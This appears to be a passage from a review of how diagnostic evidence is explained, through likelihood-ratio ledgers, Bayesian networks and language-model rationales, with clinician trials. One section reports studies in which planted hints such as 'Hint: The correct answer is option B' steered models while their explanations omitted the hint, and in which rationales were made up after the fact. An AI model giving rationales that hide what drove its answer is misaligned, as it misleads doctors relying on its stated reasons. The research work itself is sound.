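When tests are grouped on one line, the doctor can no longer see how much each one contributed. This is less of a loss than it seems, because each test's share depended on the order of the lines anyway. Hiding a disagreement between the tests is worse. The line should always list the individual results, because a weight of 0.0 can mean that one test was raised and the other normal, which a doctor would want to know.

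Large groups also need a lot of data. If each test can be raised, normal or missing, two tests have eight combinations with at least one result, and five tests have 242. Many of those 242 will have occurred in hardly any patients.

### Choosing the groups

The obvious guides are physiology and expert judgement, but either might have missed the link between the two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome.

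Statistical tests can find such pairs, provided the developer runs them separately in patients with and without the disease. The difficulty is having enough patients in each group. An observed correlation of 0.2 is statistically significant only with about 100 patients, and even 0.6 isn't significant with eight.

A computer can also search for groups of findings, with mixed results. *Induction and Uncertainty Management Techniques Applied to Veterinary Medical Diagnosis* describes a program that searched the records of 253 horses with abdominal pain for sets of up to three signs whose joint weight differed significantly from zero. Its developers wanted groups because some signs, such as a fast pulse, fast breathing and a high temperature, are obviously dependent. But in the printed ledger for one horse with all three, the signs appear on different lines, so the program still added them as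 separate evidence.

The total is also hard to check. The seven weights in the ledger add up to 3.57, and the program gave an 80% probability that the horse had a lesion requiring surgery, but the printout shows neither the prior nor the base of the logarithms. If the logarithms are natural, the prior would have to be about 10%, much lower than the 61% of horses in another referred group that were surgical cases.

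### Discarding evidence

A later version of the horse program discarded any group of findings that depended on stronger evidence it had already chosen. *Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence incorporating Statistical Data* compares this with a simpler rule that only limits how far the chosen groups may overlap. The program did worse than the simpler rule when it checked independence only in pairs, but did better at several cut-offs on 68 new horses when it also checked combinations of three. It also did better than logistic regression, but that comparison isn't fair because the regression could be tried on only 38 of those horses, as the others lacked a finding it needed.

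For the invented patient, a program that keeps white cells and discards C-reactive protein gives 75% instead of 82%. That is a modest error in a safe-looking direction. The errors are larger when the tests disagree, as these probabilities from the blood tests alone show:

| White cells | C-reactive protein | Counted separately | C-reactive protein discarded | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | Raised | 80% | 50% | 60% |
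| Raised | Normal | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Normal | Raised | 20% | 6% | 20% |
| Normal | Normal | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |

The grouped figures are the actual shares of patients with appendicitis. Discarding the second test result causes the largest error when it contradicts the first. In the second row, the program discards a normal result that should have lowered the patient's probability of appendicitis from 50% back to 20%.

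Still, discarding is practical because the developer needs no joint weights, and every remaining line is an ordinary likelihood ratio that a doctor can look up. It makes sense when two findings are nearly the same, such as a temperature and a nurse's note of fever. For two different tests, grouping is better if the hospital has enough records to estimate the joint weight.

### A network for the invented patient

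Grouping shows only that findings belong together. A Bayesian network can also show why. It consists of a diagram and a set of probability tables. Each node in the diagram stands for a fact about the patient, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends directly on the first. In medical networks the arrows usually run from causes to effects.

```
appendicitis --> inflammation --> raised white cells
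     |                |
     |                +---------> raised C-reactive protein
     |
     +--------------------------> migration of pain
```

Each node needs a table that gives its probability for every state of the nodes pointing to it.

| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 20% |
| Inflammation | 86.4% with appendicitis, 13.6% without |
| Raised white cells | 91.2% with inflammation, 8.8% without |
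| Raised C-reactive protein | 91.2% with inflammation, 8.8% without |
| Migration of pain | 60% with appendicitis, 20% without |

Nobody observes the inflammation itself, so it is a hidden node. With these figures, the network reproduces the invented hospital's counts for the two tests.

The missing arrows also represent claims. The two blood tests have no arrow between them, so if we know whether a patient has inflammation, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the result of the other. Appendicitis has no arrow to either test, so it affects them only by causing inflammation.

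Write D for appendicitis, I for inflammation, W and C for the two raised tests and M for migration. The diagram then lets the program calculate the probability of any complete description of a patient by multiplying one entry from each table:

P(D, I, W, C, M) = P(D) × P(I given D) × P(W given I) × P(C given I) × P(M given D)

Where something is unknown, the program adds up the products for all its possible states. For two raised blood tests, it adds the cases with and without inflammation:

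with appendicitis: 0.2 × (0.864 × 0.912² + 0.136 × 0.088²) = 0.144

without appendicitis: 0.8 × (0.136 × 0.912² + 0.864 × 0.088²) = 0.096

The probability of appendicitis is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.096), or 60%. Entering the tests one at a time shows why the second adds so little.

| What the program knows | Probability of inflammation | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 28% | 20% |
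| White cells raised | 80% | 50% |
| C-reactive protein raised too | 98% | 60% |
| Inflammation certain | 100% | 61% |

The white cell count has already made inflammation likely, so C-reactive protein can only confirm it. The last row shows the limit that no number of inflammation tests can exceed. Migration of pain doesn't depend on the inflammation node, so it keeps its full likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the patient's probability to 82%.

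The network also works when tests are missing. If nobody has measured C-reactive protein, the program sums over both possible results, and the patient's probability of appendicitis stays at 50%. The network also needs fewer probabilities than a large group of findings does. With ten tests attached to the inflammation node, the tables for appendicitis, inflammation and the tests contain 23 probabilities, while a full joint table for appendicitis and the ten tests contains 2,047.

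A real network for injured patients contains the same structure. In *Clinical Evidence Framework for Bayesian Networks*, Perkins and colleagues describe a model that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, soon after the patient reaches hospital. One of its hidden nodes is hypoperfusion, meaning that too little oxygen reaches the tissues, and it affects both the lactate level and the acidity of the blood. In a simplified version of the model, the average lactate is 1.7 without hypoperfusion, 4.5 while the body compensates for it and 8.2 when the body no longer can.

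### One extra arrow per finding

A program that assumes independence is a simple Bayesian network, often called naive Bayes, whose only arrows run from the disease to each finding. Tree-augmented naive Bayes, which Friedman and colleagues studied, also allows each finding an arrow from one other finding, so it falls between naive Bayes and a general network. *Students' learning style detection using tree augmented naive Bayes*, which applies the method to education, calls it a good compromise because it captures strong dependencies and is simple enough to avoid fitting noise.

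To choose the extra arrows, the computer measures how strongly each pair of findings is related among patients with the same disease status, then keeps the strongest links that form a tree. For the invented patient, it would add an arrow from white cells to C-reactive protein, so the table for C-reactive protein would have four entries.

| White cells | C-reactive protein raised, with appendicitis | C-reactive protein raised, without |
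|---|---|---|
| Raised | 90% | 60% |
| Normal | 40% | 10% |

This gives the correct 60% for two raised tests without a hidden node. With five tests for inflammation, one extra arrow per test can't represent all the overlap, so some double counting would remain. A doctor might also take the arrow to mean that white cells cause C-reactive protein to rise.

### Explaining a network's prediction

The most developed explanation of a clinical network also concerns coagulopathy. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that explains each prediction in three levels of detail.

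**Level 1** lists the findings that matter. The program removes one finding at a time, recalculates the probability of the disease and measures how far it has moved from p to q. The measure is the Hellinger distance:

√( ½ × [ (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))² ] )

The measure of change in probability runs from 0 to 1, and a change close to certainty counts for more than an equal change in the middle. The program starts with a high threshold and lowers it until at least half of the findings are on the list. A finding supports the prediction if it moves the probability in the same direction as all the evidence together, and opposes the prediction if it moves the probability the other way.

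**Level 2** lists the hidden nodes through which the findings act and shows how each node's probability has changed. The program considers only the disease's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. It includes these other causes because they can explain an effect away, as the large breakfast explained the high glucose.

**Level 3** shows which findings support or oppose each hidden node.

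Level 1 would mislead a doctor about the invented patient, whose full probability is 82%.

| Removed | Probability without it | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| White cells | 75% | 0.06 |
| C-reactive protein | 75% | 0.06 |
| Migration of pain | 60% | 0.17 |
| Both blood tests | 43% | 0.29 |

Removing one finding at a time makes migration look about three times as important as either blood test, although the two tests together matter more than migration. If the record contained the same white cell count twice, removing either copy would change nothing, so both would score zero. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single findings can miss important ones, but they accept the risk because trying every combination would take too long in an emergency.

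The opposite method, adding each finding on its own to the prior, can lead doctors to overestimate the combined effect of correlated findings. Kyrimi and Marsh's *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in ‘Hybrid’ Bayesian Networks* describes an older program, BANTER, that works this way. In BANTER, each blood test would raise the patient's probability from 20% to 50%, and nothing would warn the doctor against adding the two effects.

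The deeper levels correct this. Level 2 would show inflammation rising from 28% to 99%, and level 3 would list both blood tests under it. A doctor who stops at level 1 wouldn't see that the tests belong together.

In a real case from Kyrimi and colleagues, a patient had an 11% risk of coagulopathy. Fluids before arrival, a low level of consciousness, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury supported a raised risk. A systolic blood pressure of 168, a low lactate and the absence of a long bone fracture opposed it. Level 2 explained these conflicting findings by showing that the patient had a 49% probability of severe tissue injury but a 95% probability of normal blood supply to the tissues.

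The wording was less helpful. The program reported a "14% increase" in risk, meaning a rise from 10% to roughly 11%. It also marked three findings as very important. A finding gets that label if removing it alone changes the prediction more than removing all the evidence would. Here the evidence for and against nearly cancelled out, so a finding could get the label without having a large effect.

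### What clinicians made of it

Kyrimi and colleagues tested the explanation on 16 clinicians, who each assessed ten cases before and after receiving the model's prediction. For half of the cases they also received the explanation.

In 71% of the 160 initial assessments, the explanation contained at least half of the findings that the clinician had named as important. This is weaker support than it seems, because explanations would often meet that threshold by chance. The program lists at least half of all the findings by design, and the researchers didn't count extra findings against it.

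The explanation made no detectable difference to trust in the prediction (p = 0.82). For patients with coagulopathy, clinicians gave higher risk assessments with the explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.048). This increase is barely significant and is one of several comparisons, so it might be due to chance. For patients without coagulopathy, the explanation did not lower the assessments (p = 0.98). The clinicians' planned actions stayed the same throughout.

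They rated 65.2% of the explanations as clear. They liked level 1 but found level 3 too wordy, and one asked why blood in the chest was described as "very important" at first and only partially supporting later.

The researchers selected only cases that the model got right, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanation helps clinicians notice a wrong prediction or makes them more likely to accept it. The participants were also very experienced, and Kyrimi and colleagues point out that trauma teams follow standard steps when a patient arrives, whatever a program predicts.

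### Sources behind the arrows

An explanation of one prediction does not show whether the network itself is right, so Yet and colleagues attach evidence to the network's parts. A clinician browsing the coagulopathy network can click on a node, an arrow or a probability table and see the publication, dataset or expert behind it. The page also shows conflicting studies and anything the developers knowingly left out, such as heavy drinking, which can raise lactate without hypoperfusion. Developers can also search for arrows that have no supporting evidence.

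The most useful entry for correlated findings may be the one for an excluded relation, which records evidence of a link between two nodes that the network doesn't connect directly. A study showing that inflammation raises C-reactive protein supports an arrow between those two nodes, but the patient's 60% also depends on the two blood tests being independent once inflammation is accounted for, which the study doesn't show.

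Yet and colleagues demonstrated the system to 16 people, 15 of them clinicians, at a trauma meeting and then gave them a questionnaire. Over 90% thought it could be used in practice, and 75% said they were unlikely to use a black-box model even if its published performance was good. The respondents were giving opinions after a half-hour presentation by the developers, and there was no comparison group. Their answers show that clinicians like the idea of checking a model's sources, but the study did not test whether they would do so with a patient waiting.

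### What a network costs

Building a network takes much more work than adding up published ratios. Wu, Mascaro and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia*, needed six to eight experts, four workshops and five surveys to build a network of 62 variables. They had data on 230 children, of whom only 25 had confirmed bacterial pneumonia. So they set the probabilities for seven variables from expert judgement alone and combined judgement with data for another 39.

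A network's predictions can depend heavily on those numbers. When Wu and colleagues varied their assumptions about how readily each germ causes pneumonia by up to 20%, the predicted share of cases involving typical bacteria ranged from 12% to 50%. The network still separated confirmed bacterial cases from the rest fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 when it had all the results, including white cell count and C-reactive protein. Without the blood tests, the AUC was 0.71.

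The diagram may also be wrong in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. Wu and colleagues note that two networks can represent different causal claims and have identical statistical properties. In the invented data, a hidden inflammation node, an arrow from white cells to C-reactive protein and an arrow in the reverse direction all fit the counts for the two tests exactly. Only the first matches the physiology, and a developer can't learn that from the data. If she leaves out both the hidden node and an arrow between the tests, the network double counts the evidence again, and the diagram makes the error look carefully reasoned.

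A network that is correct at one hospital can still be wrong at another. Suppose 30% of the patients without appendicitis at the second hospital have inflammation from other causes, instead of 13.6%. The probability of appendicitis after two raised tests is then 41%, but the imported network gives 60%. A grouped weight of +7.8 would be wrong by the same amount. The network is easier to repair, though, because the developer only has to change one entry in the inflammation table.

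Only tests on new patients can settle whether a network works elsewhere. The review *Early Identification of Acute Traumatic Coagulopathy Using Clinical Prediction Tools* concluded that no tool for predicting the condition had been validated enough to count as reliable and widely applicable. Perkins, Yet and colleagues have since reported, in *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, that they trained their network on 600 patients and tested it on new ones, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly. Several of the same researchers argue in a letter, *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression*, that such networks may be more accurate and easier to use than logistic regression, but these researchers are judging their own approach.

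The clinician also has more to read. A grouped ledger for the invented patient has three lines, while a full explanation of her network covers the findings, the hidden node and the links between them. A language model could phrase the network's ratios more smoothly, but someone would have to check that it hadn't changed them. Pictures may be quicker to read than text. In *A Visual Approach to Explainable Clinical Decision Support*, Müller, Stöhr and colleagues (2019) replaced text with symbols for a network on cancer of the larynx. Their display separates supporting from contradictory findings and marks those that would change the recommendation. The two specialists who assessed it recommended it for routine use, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how well it would work in a busy clinic.

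## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose without anyone building a network first. Given the chart of the invented patient with abdominal pain, it might write that appendicitis is most likely, supported by raised white cells, raised C-reactive protein and migration of pain. This explanation gives no weights for the findings, and it may not describe how the model arrived at appendicitis.

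### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces both the list of possible diagnoses and the reasons beside it this way. The calculation behind each token can involve billions of numbers, which the text doesn't show.

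If the model names the diagnosis first, the reasons it gives afterward can't have influenced the diagnosis, and the model is writing them to fit it. If it writes the reasons first, which researchers call chain of thought, they become part of its input and can influence the diagnosis. But the chart is also in the input, so the model might have given the same diagnosis whatever reasons it wrote.

The probability of a token is also different from the probability of a disease. A model may give the word "appendicitis" a probability of 90% because doctors usually write it after similar descriptions of a patient. The title of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* includes the warning that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability".

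AMIE, the chatbot from the Boston clinic study, generates its lists of diagnoses in this way. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci et al., 2025) describes another such project, from Harvard Medical School and several Boston hospitals. The AMIE study counted how often the final diagnosis was on the list. That is the right test of the list, but it can't show whether a written reason played any part in producing the list.

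A rationale can be useful without being faithful, because a doctor can check each stated finding against the chart. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment, described in the next section, in which radiologists did best when they saw step-by-step reasoning.

### Planting a cue

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the answer and the rationale change together. The early results came from outside medicine. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that the models never mentioned in their explanations. According to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models made up reasoning after the fact on realistic prompts without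 planted cues, at rates that varied widely between models.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to medicine. The researchers gave 100 multiple-choice exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind AMIE. In one test they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when B was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
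|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

The keyword search for mentions of the hint in the explanations may have missed subtle ones. Following an explicit hint can also be reasonable, because users who say they know the answer often do. A subtler cue misled the models less often. When the correct answer to every worked example was option B, they wrongly chose B on only 1 or 2% of the test questions.

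Researchers disagree about whether an explanation is unfaithful if it omits a hint that influenced the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes one side in its title, while another paper argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A rationale could describe real steps and still omit one that may be important to a doctor. Suppose she types that she suspects appendicitis, and the model agrees partly for that reason but cites only the blood tests. If she takes this as an independent second opinion, she counts her own suspicion twice.

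### Removing or changing a finding

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to attach a short quotation from the question to every step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the stated reasons often didn't determine the answers.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test can't distinguish an irrelevant finding from a redundant one. Suppose a model correctly calculates that the invented patient has an 82% probability of appendicitis, and names all three findings as its reasons. Removing any one of them leaves the probability above 50%, as the previous section showed, so this faithful rationale would score zero. Only removing both blood tests takes the probability below 50%. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps misses these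 interactions and gives only a lower bound.

Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points, so the removals did more harm than good. The paper also reports that removals helped more often than they harmed, but this compares rates from different groups of questions. For ChatGPT-5, the rate of helpful removals comes from the eight questions it had got wrong, and the rate of harmful ones from the 92 it had got right.

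In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions, changing findings rather than removing them. They turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", swapped "mild" and "severe", or changed the patient's age or sex. For 11 of the models, they checked both the new answer and the new rationale. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, but Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same drug.

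In 72.9% of cases, the rationale did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. In only 2.9% did both change. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. The evidence of a fault is therefore the omission from the rationale, but an omission can be accurate. For example, if the model ignores the patient's age because it doesn't matter to the question, the rationale can correctly leave it out. The 72.9% figure therefore probably overstates how often the rationales were unfaithful.

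Xu and colleagues also ran two tests that don't depend on what the rationale mentions. Deleting, altering or reordering steps in the written reasoning changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking for written reasoning did not improve accuracy in the typical model. These results suggest that the models could mostly answer such questions without the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer, but add that it need not mislead anyone. However, the 11 models with readable rationales were small and much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

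Measuring how much the scores of candidate diagnoses change is more informative than checking only whether the top diagnosis changes. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) removes a group of related findings from a case and scores the candidate diagnoses again. In one case, removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, sharply reduced that diagnosis's lead in two models. Only one of them then ranked another disease first, so a test that checked only the top diagnosis would have missed the effect in the other.

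*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the same idea to produce explanations. The program edits findings in a case and measures each finding's support by how much the model's confidence changes. If it removes findings one at a time, it will understate the support from correlated findings, as the first level of the coagulopathy network's explanation can.

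All the tests on exam questions are also limited because a model choosing among four or five options has less to explain than one writing its own list of diagnoses. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that nobody has extended the removal test to free-text diagnoses, which systems like AMIE produce.

### Probabilities before and after a test

A model could at least put numbers in its rationale, but the numbers may be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) asked a language model for the probability of disease before and after a test in five cases, 100 times each, and compared the answers with those of 553 clinicians. These are the median estimates for pneumonia, with the likelihood ratios they imply:

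| | Reference | Language model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 25% | 50% |
| Implied ratio, positive result | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Implied ratio, negative result | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

After a negative result, the model's 25% is much closer to the reference than the clinicians' 50%, but partly because its starting estimate was too high and it then lowered that estimate too much. With the correct likelihood ratio, it would have gone from 72% to about 46%. A doctor who saw only the final figure would not know that the model had treated the test as much stronger evidence than it is.

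Across the five cases, the model had smaller errors than the clinicians before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it did better than them in two cases, about as well in two and worse in one. The model is old, so the size of its errors is weak evidence of the size of current models' errors.

A newer study, Zeng and Zhang's *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), shows how a prior can distort an estimate. Models repeatedly estimated the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours, using data from 2,000 patients at up to four times during their first day. In some runs, the prompt also included the model's previous estimate.

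Zeng and Zhang then kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points on average. A higher prior should normally give a higher posterior, but this prompt summarised the last 24 hours of measurements, which already covered the period the previous estimate was based on. Using that estimate as well counts the same evidence twice, as when a clinician adds a white cell count that a colleague has already included in the prior.

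Including the previous estimate increased the error more often than it reduced it in all eight models tested. Warning the main model that the estimate might be wrong or outdated slightly increased its average error. That model was small and hardly better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator (an AUC of about 0.54), so a better predictor might behave differently.

### One reason in five forms

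Suppose a rationale for the invented patient cites raised white cells, a high share of neutrophils, raised C-reactive protein, fever and a fast pulse as evidence of appendicitis. If all five matter only as signs of inflammation, they can't raise her probability of appendicitis above 61%, the limit in the network from the previous section. A rationale that cites only raised white cells and migration of pain supports a probability of 75%. A reader can't tell that the shorter list is stronger evidence unless the rationale gives the findings weights or at least groups them.

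Copied notes make this worse because a doctor may paste yesterday's note into today's, so a single fever can appear in a chart on five different days. A model reading the whole chart has to identify these entries as one measurement. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) studies a related problem outside medicine by splitting or merging records while keeping their content the same. As its title states, grouping affects how much weight a model gives the evidence. The paper also cites work on 13 models in which repeating a claim could reverse the models' preference between sources.

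In a more reassuring medical result, Zeng and Zhang found that the model's estimate stayed exactly the same in 97% of cases when they added information they classed as redundant. The model seems not to have treated repeated data as new evidence, although an earlier estimate based on much the same data still changed its answer.

The most precise experiment, reported in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), did not involve patients. Models received six reports about a hidden fact that was either true or false, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared their errors, from not at all to exact copies. The prompt disclosed all of this, so each answer could be compared with the correct probability.

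One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. For three agreeing reports from the same source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 in effect treated them as.

| Correlation of errors within a source | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

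Haiku counted three copies as almost three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at the two middle levels, while GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight. Opus and Sol ran with their built-in reasoning on, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off. This might explain part of the difference, although all four models could write out steps before answering.

Telling a model to count each source only once helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and did worse as a result. With independent reports, their answers were typically about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. Prompting a model to ignore related findings would probably do similar damage in medicine, because C-reactive protein still adds some information to the white cell count and can contradict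 it.

The prompt stated how strongly the reports were correlated, so even the accurate models had information they wouldn't have with a patient. The result shows that they can do the calculation, but not that they can supply the correlation between white cells and C-reactive protein in patients without appendicitis. A patient's chart doesn't contain that number.

There is little evidence from medicine. Shao and colleagues cite a study of medical verification by Krishna and colleagues, in which models overweighted evidence with a shared origin. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reserves the top mark on its updating item for answers that avoid double-counting related findings. However, graders are supposed to skip that item when the model sees the patient's information only once, even though double-counting can happen just as easily in those cases.

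None of these studies directly measures how far a language model overstates a diagnosis when a patient's findings are correlated. *BayesPath* (2026) comes closest. Its software examines a tissue slide one view at a time, gets a report on each view and combines the reports, which tend to repeat the same mistakes. Multiplying the reports' scores on cancer slides gave the right diagnosis in 30.9% of cases, with an average confidence of 99.6% whether it was right or wrong. But an ordinary program did this double counting, not a language model. A language model that combined the same reports was right in 33.9% of cases, and the study did not measure its confidence.

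### Letting a program do the arithmetic

One solution is to have a probabilistic model calculate the numbers and a language model put them into words. In *BayesPath*, a separate Bayesian calculation was more accurate than a language model keeping track of the probabilities itself, even when the prompt warned that the reports repeat mistakes.

In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens (2026) tested the idea in legal evidence. He gave GPT-5.4 four small Bayesian networks and asked it to explain a likelihood ratio from each. In one version of the task, the model had to calculate the ratio from the network's tables. In another, it also received the correct ratio and the relevant probabilities and was told not to recalculate them. He ran each version 100 times per network.

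Without help, the model was nearly always right on three of the networks. The fourth concerned a violent crime in which investigators found a trace of the victim on the suspect and then a trace of the suspect on the victim. Contact between the two people explains both traces, so the second adds less once the first is known. The correct ratio for the second trace is about 18 (12.6 decibans), but in nearly half of the runs the model gave about 390 (25.9 decibans), which is the ratio for that trace considered alone.

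This is double counting, and the explanation hid it. In a typical wrong answer, the model wrote that it had taken the first trace into account. It then added that the two traces were independent once the suspect's guilt or innocence was known, which is false in that network. A reader who wondered about correlation would have found a confident but incorrect answer in the explanation.

When the prompt contained the correct ratio, the model only had to copy it, and did so correctly every time. Keppens did not score the reasons in the repeated runs, but his examples show that correct numbers can come with an incomplete reason. In a network about a jury's verdict, evidence of earlier offences slightly favours innocence, because it helps to explain why an innocent person was charged. Given only the probabilities, the model correctly reported that the evidence was more likely if the person was innocent,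 but gave little idea why. It often explained why when Keppens also supplied the messages that pass between the network's nodes.

A hybrid for the invented patient would give the language model her 20% prior, a joint ratio of 6 for the blood tests, a ratio of 3 for migration of pain and the final 82%. Even then, the model might write that two separate blood tests support appendicitis, which would present the grouped results as independent evidence. It could also misstate the ratio of 6 as "six times as likely to have appendicitis", although her probability only triples, from 20% to 60%. Keppens tried to lead GPT-5.4 into a similar mistake about guilt, and it corrected him.

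The facts passed to the language model can overlap. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that measures a mole's asymmetry, border and colour. A second program picks phrases that match the image, such as "asymmetric shape", and the language model DeepSeek writes a report from the measurements and phrases. The asymmetry of one mole can therefore reach DeepSeek twice. Three dermatologists rated the system's interpretability 4.6 out of 5. But the diagnosis comes from a separate network that reads the image. Training encourages this network to represent the image in line with the three measurements but doesn't guarantee that it will, so a report can describe the mole correctly and still give reasons that the network didn't use.

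Software can catch some of these errors by comparing every number in the text with the numbers it gave the language model. A false claim that two tests are independent contains no number, so it would pass this check. The safer design is to print the grouped ledger itself and have the model write only the commentary beside it.

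## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation can be entirely correct and still not change what a doctor does. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers give clinicians written cases, show some clinicians only the software's diagnosis and others the diagnosis with an explanation, and count each group's correct answers. Many researchers also ask the clinicians how much they trust the software, but explanations often affect trust differently from accuracy.

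### Explanations of a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial of whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

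The clinicians then saw predictions from an ordinary model for some cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for others. One biased version gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the X-ray with each prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
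|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The biased model worsened clinicians' decisions far more than the ordinary model improved them. Clinicians over-relied on the biased model, meaning that they accepted its suggestions when they were wrong. The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and even that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2).

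This trial is strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, but heat maps are a weak kind of explanation. They can highlight an odd part of the X-ray, but they can't show that the model is applying the rule "aged 80 or over, therefore pneumonia". The trial didn't include a ledger, which might have exposed the bias at once by showing a large weight beside the patient's age.

### Reasons in steps

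Written reasons did better in a more recent trial. Spitzer and colleagues gave 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists, who typed in their own diagnoses. One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

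The radiologists who saw the steps were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group, 7.2 points higher than the group shown only the diagnosis, and 9.7 points higher than the group shown the list. These figures are rough because each group had only 23 to 30 members. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference, for example, runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped the radiologists notice the model's errors. The figures on how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this.

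| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers split the cases by whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

The radiologists over-relied on the AI much less with the steps than with the list, but about as much as with the bare diagnosis. They accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses with either the steps or the bare diagnosis, so the gain from adding the steps probably came from accepting more of the right ones. They accepted right diagnoses about as often when the written reasons were wrong (94%) as when they were correct (91%), which doesn't suggest that they checked the reasons closely.

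GPT-4 was also more accurate in the format with which the radiologists scored highest. It got 16 of 20 cases right when asked to reason in steps, against 15 when it gave only a diagnosis and 13 for the first entry of its list. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the radiologists scored 90% with the bare diagnosis, 96% with the list and 94% with the steps, and the format had no significant effect. That check excludes the cases where the format changed whether the model was right. An analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the steps. So step-by-step reasons probably help radiologists somewhat, but by less than the difference in the headline figures.

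The list's poor result is surprising because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. The list's errors may also have been harder to spot. The model was wrong on seven cases with the list and four with the steps, and they weren't all the same cases.

### Trials in which the advice is always right

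Suppose a doctor follows the software in a share f of cases, whether it is right or wrong. The software is right with probability a, and she is right with probability h when she goes her own way. Her accuracy is

f × a + (1 − f) × h

If an explanation makes her follow the software more often, and f rises by d, her accuracy changes by

d × (a − h)

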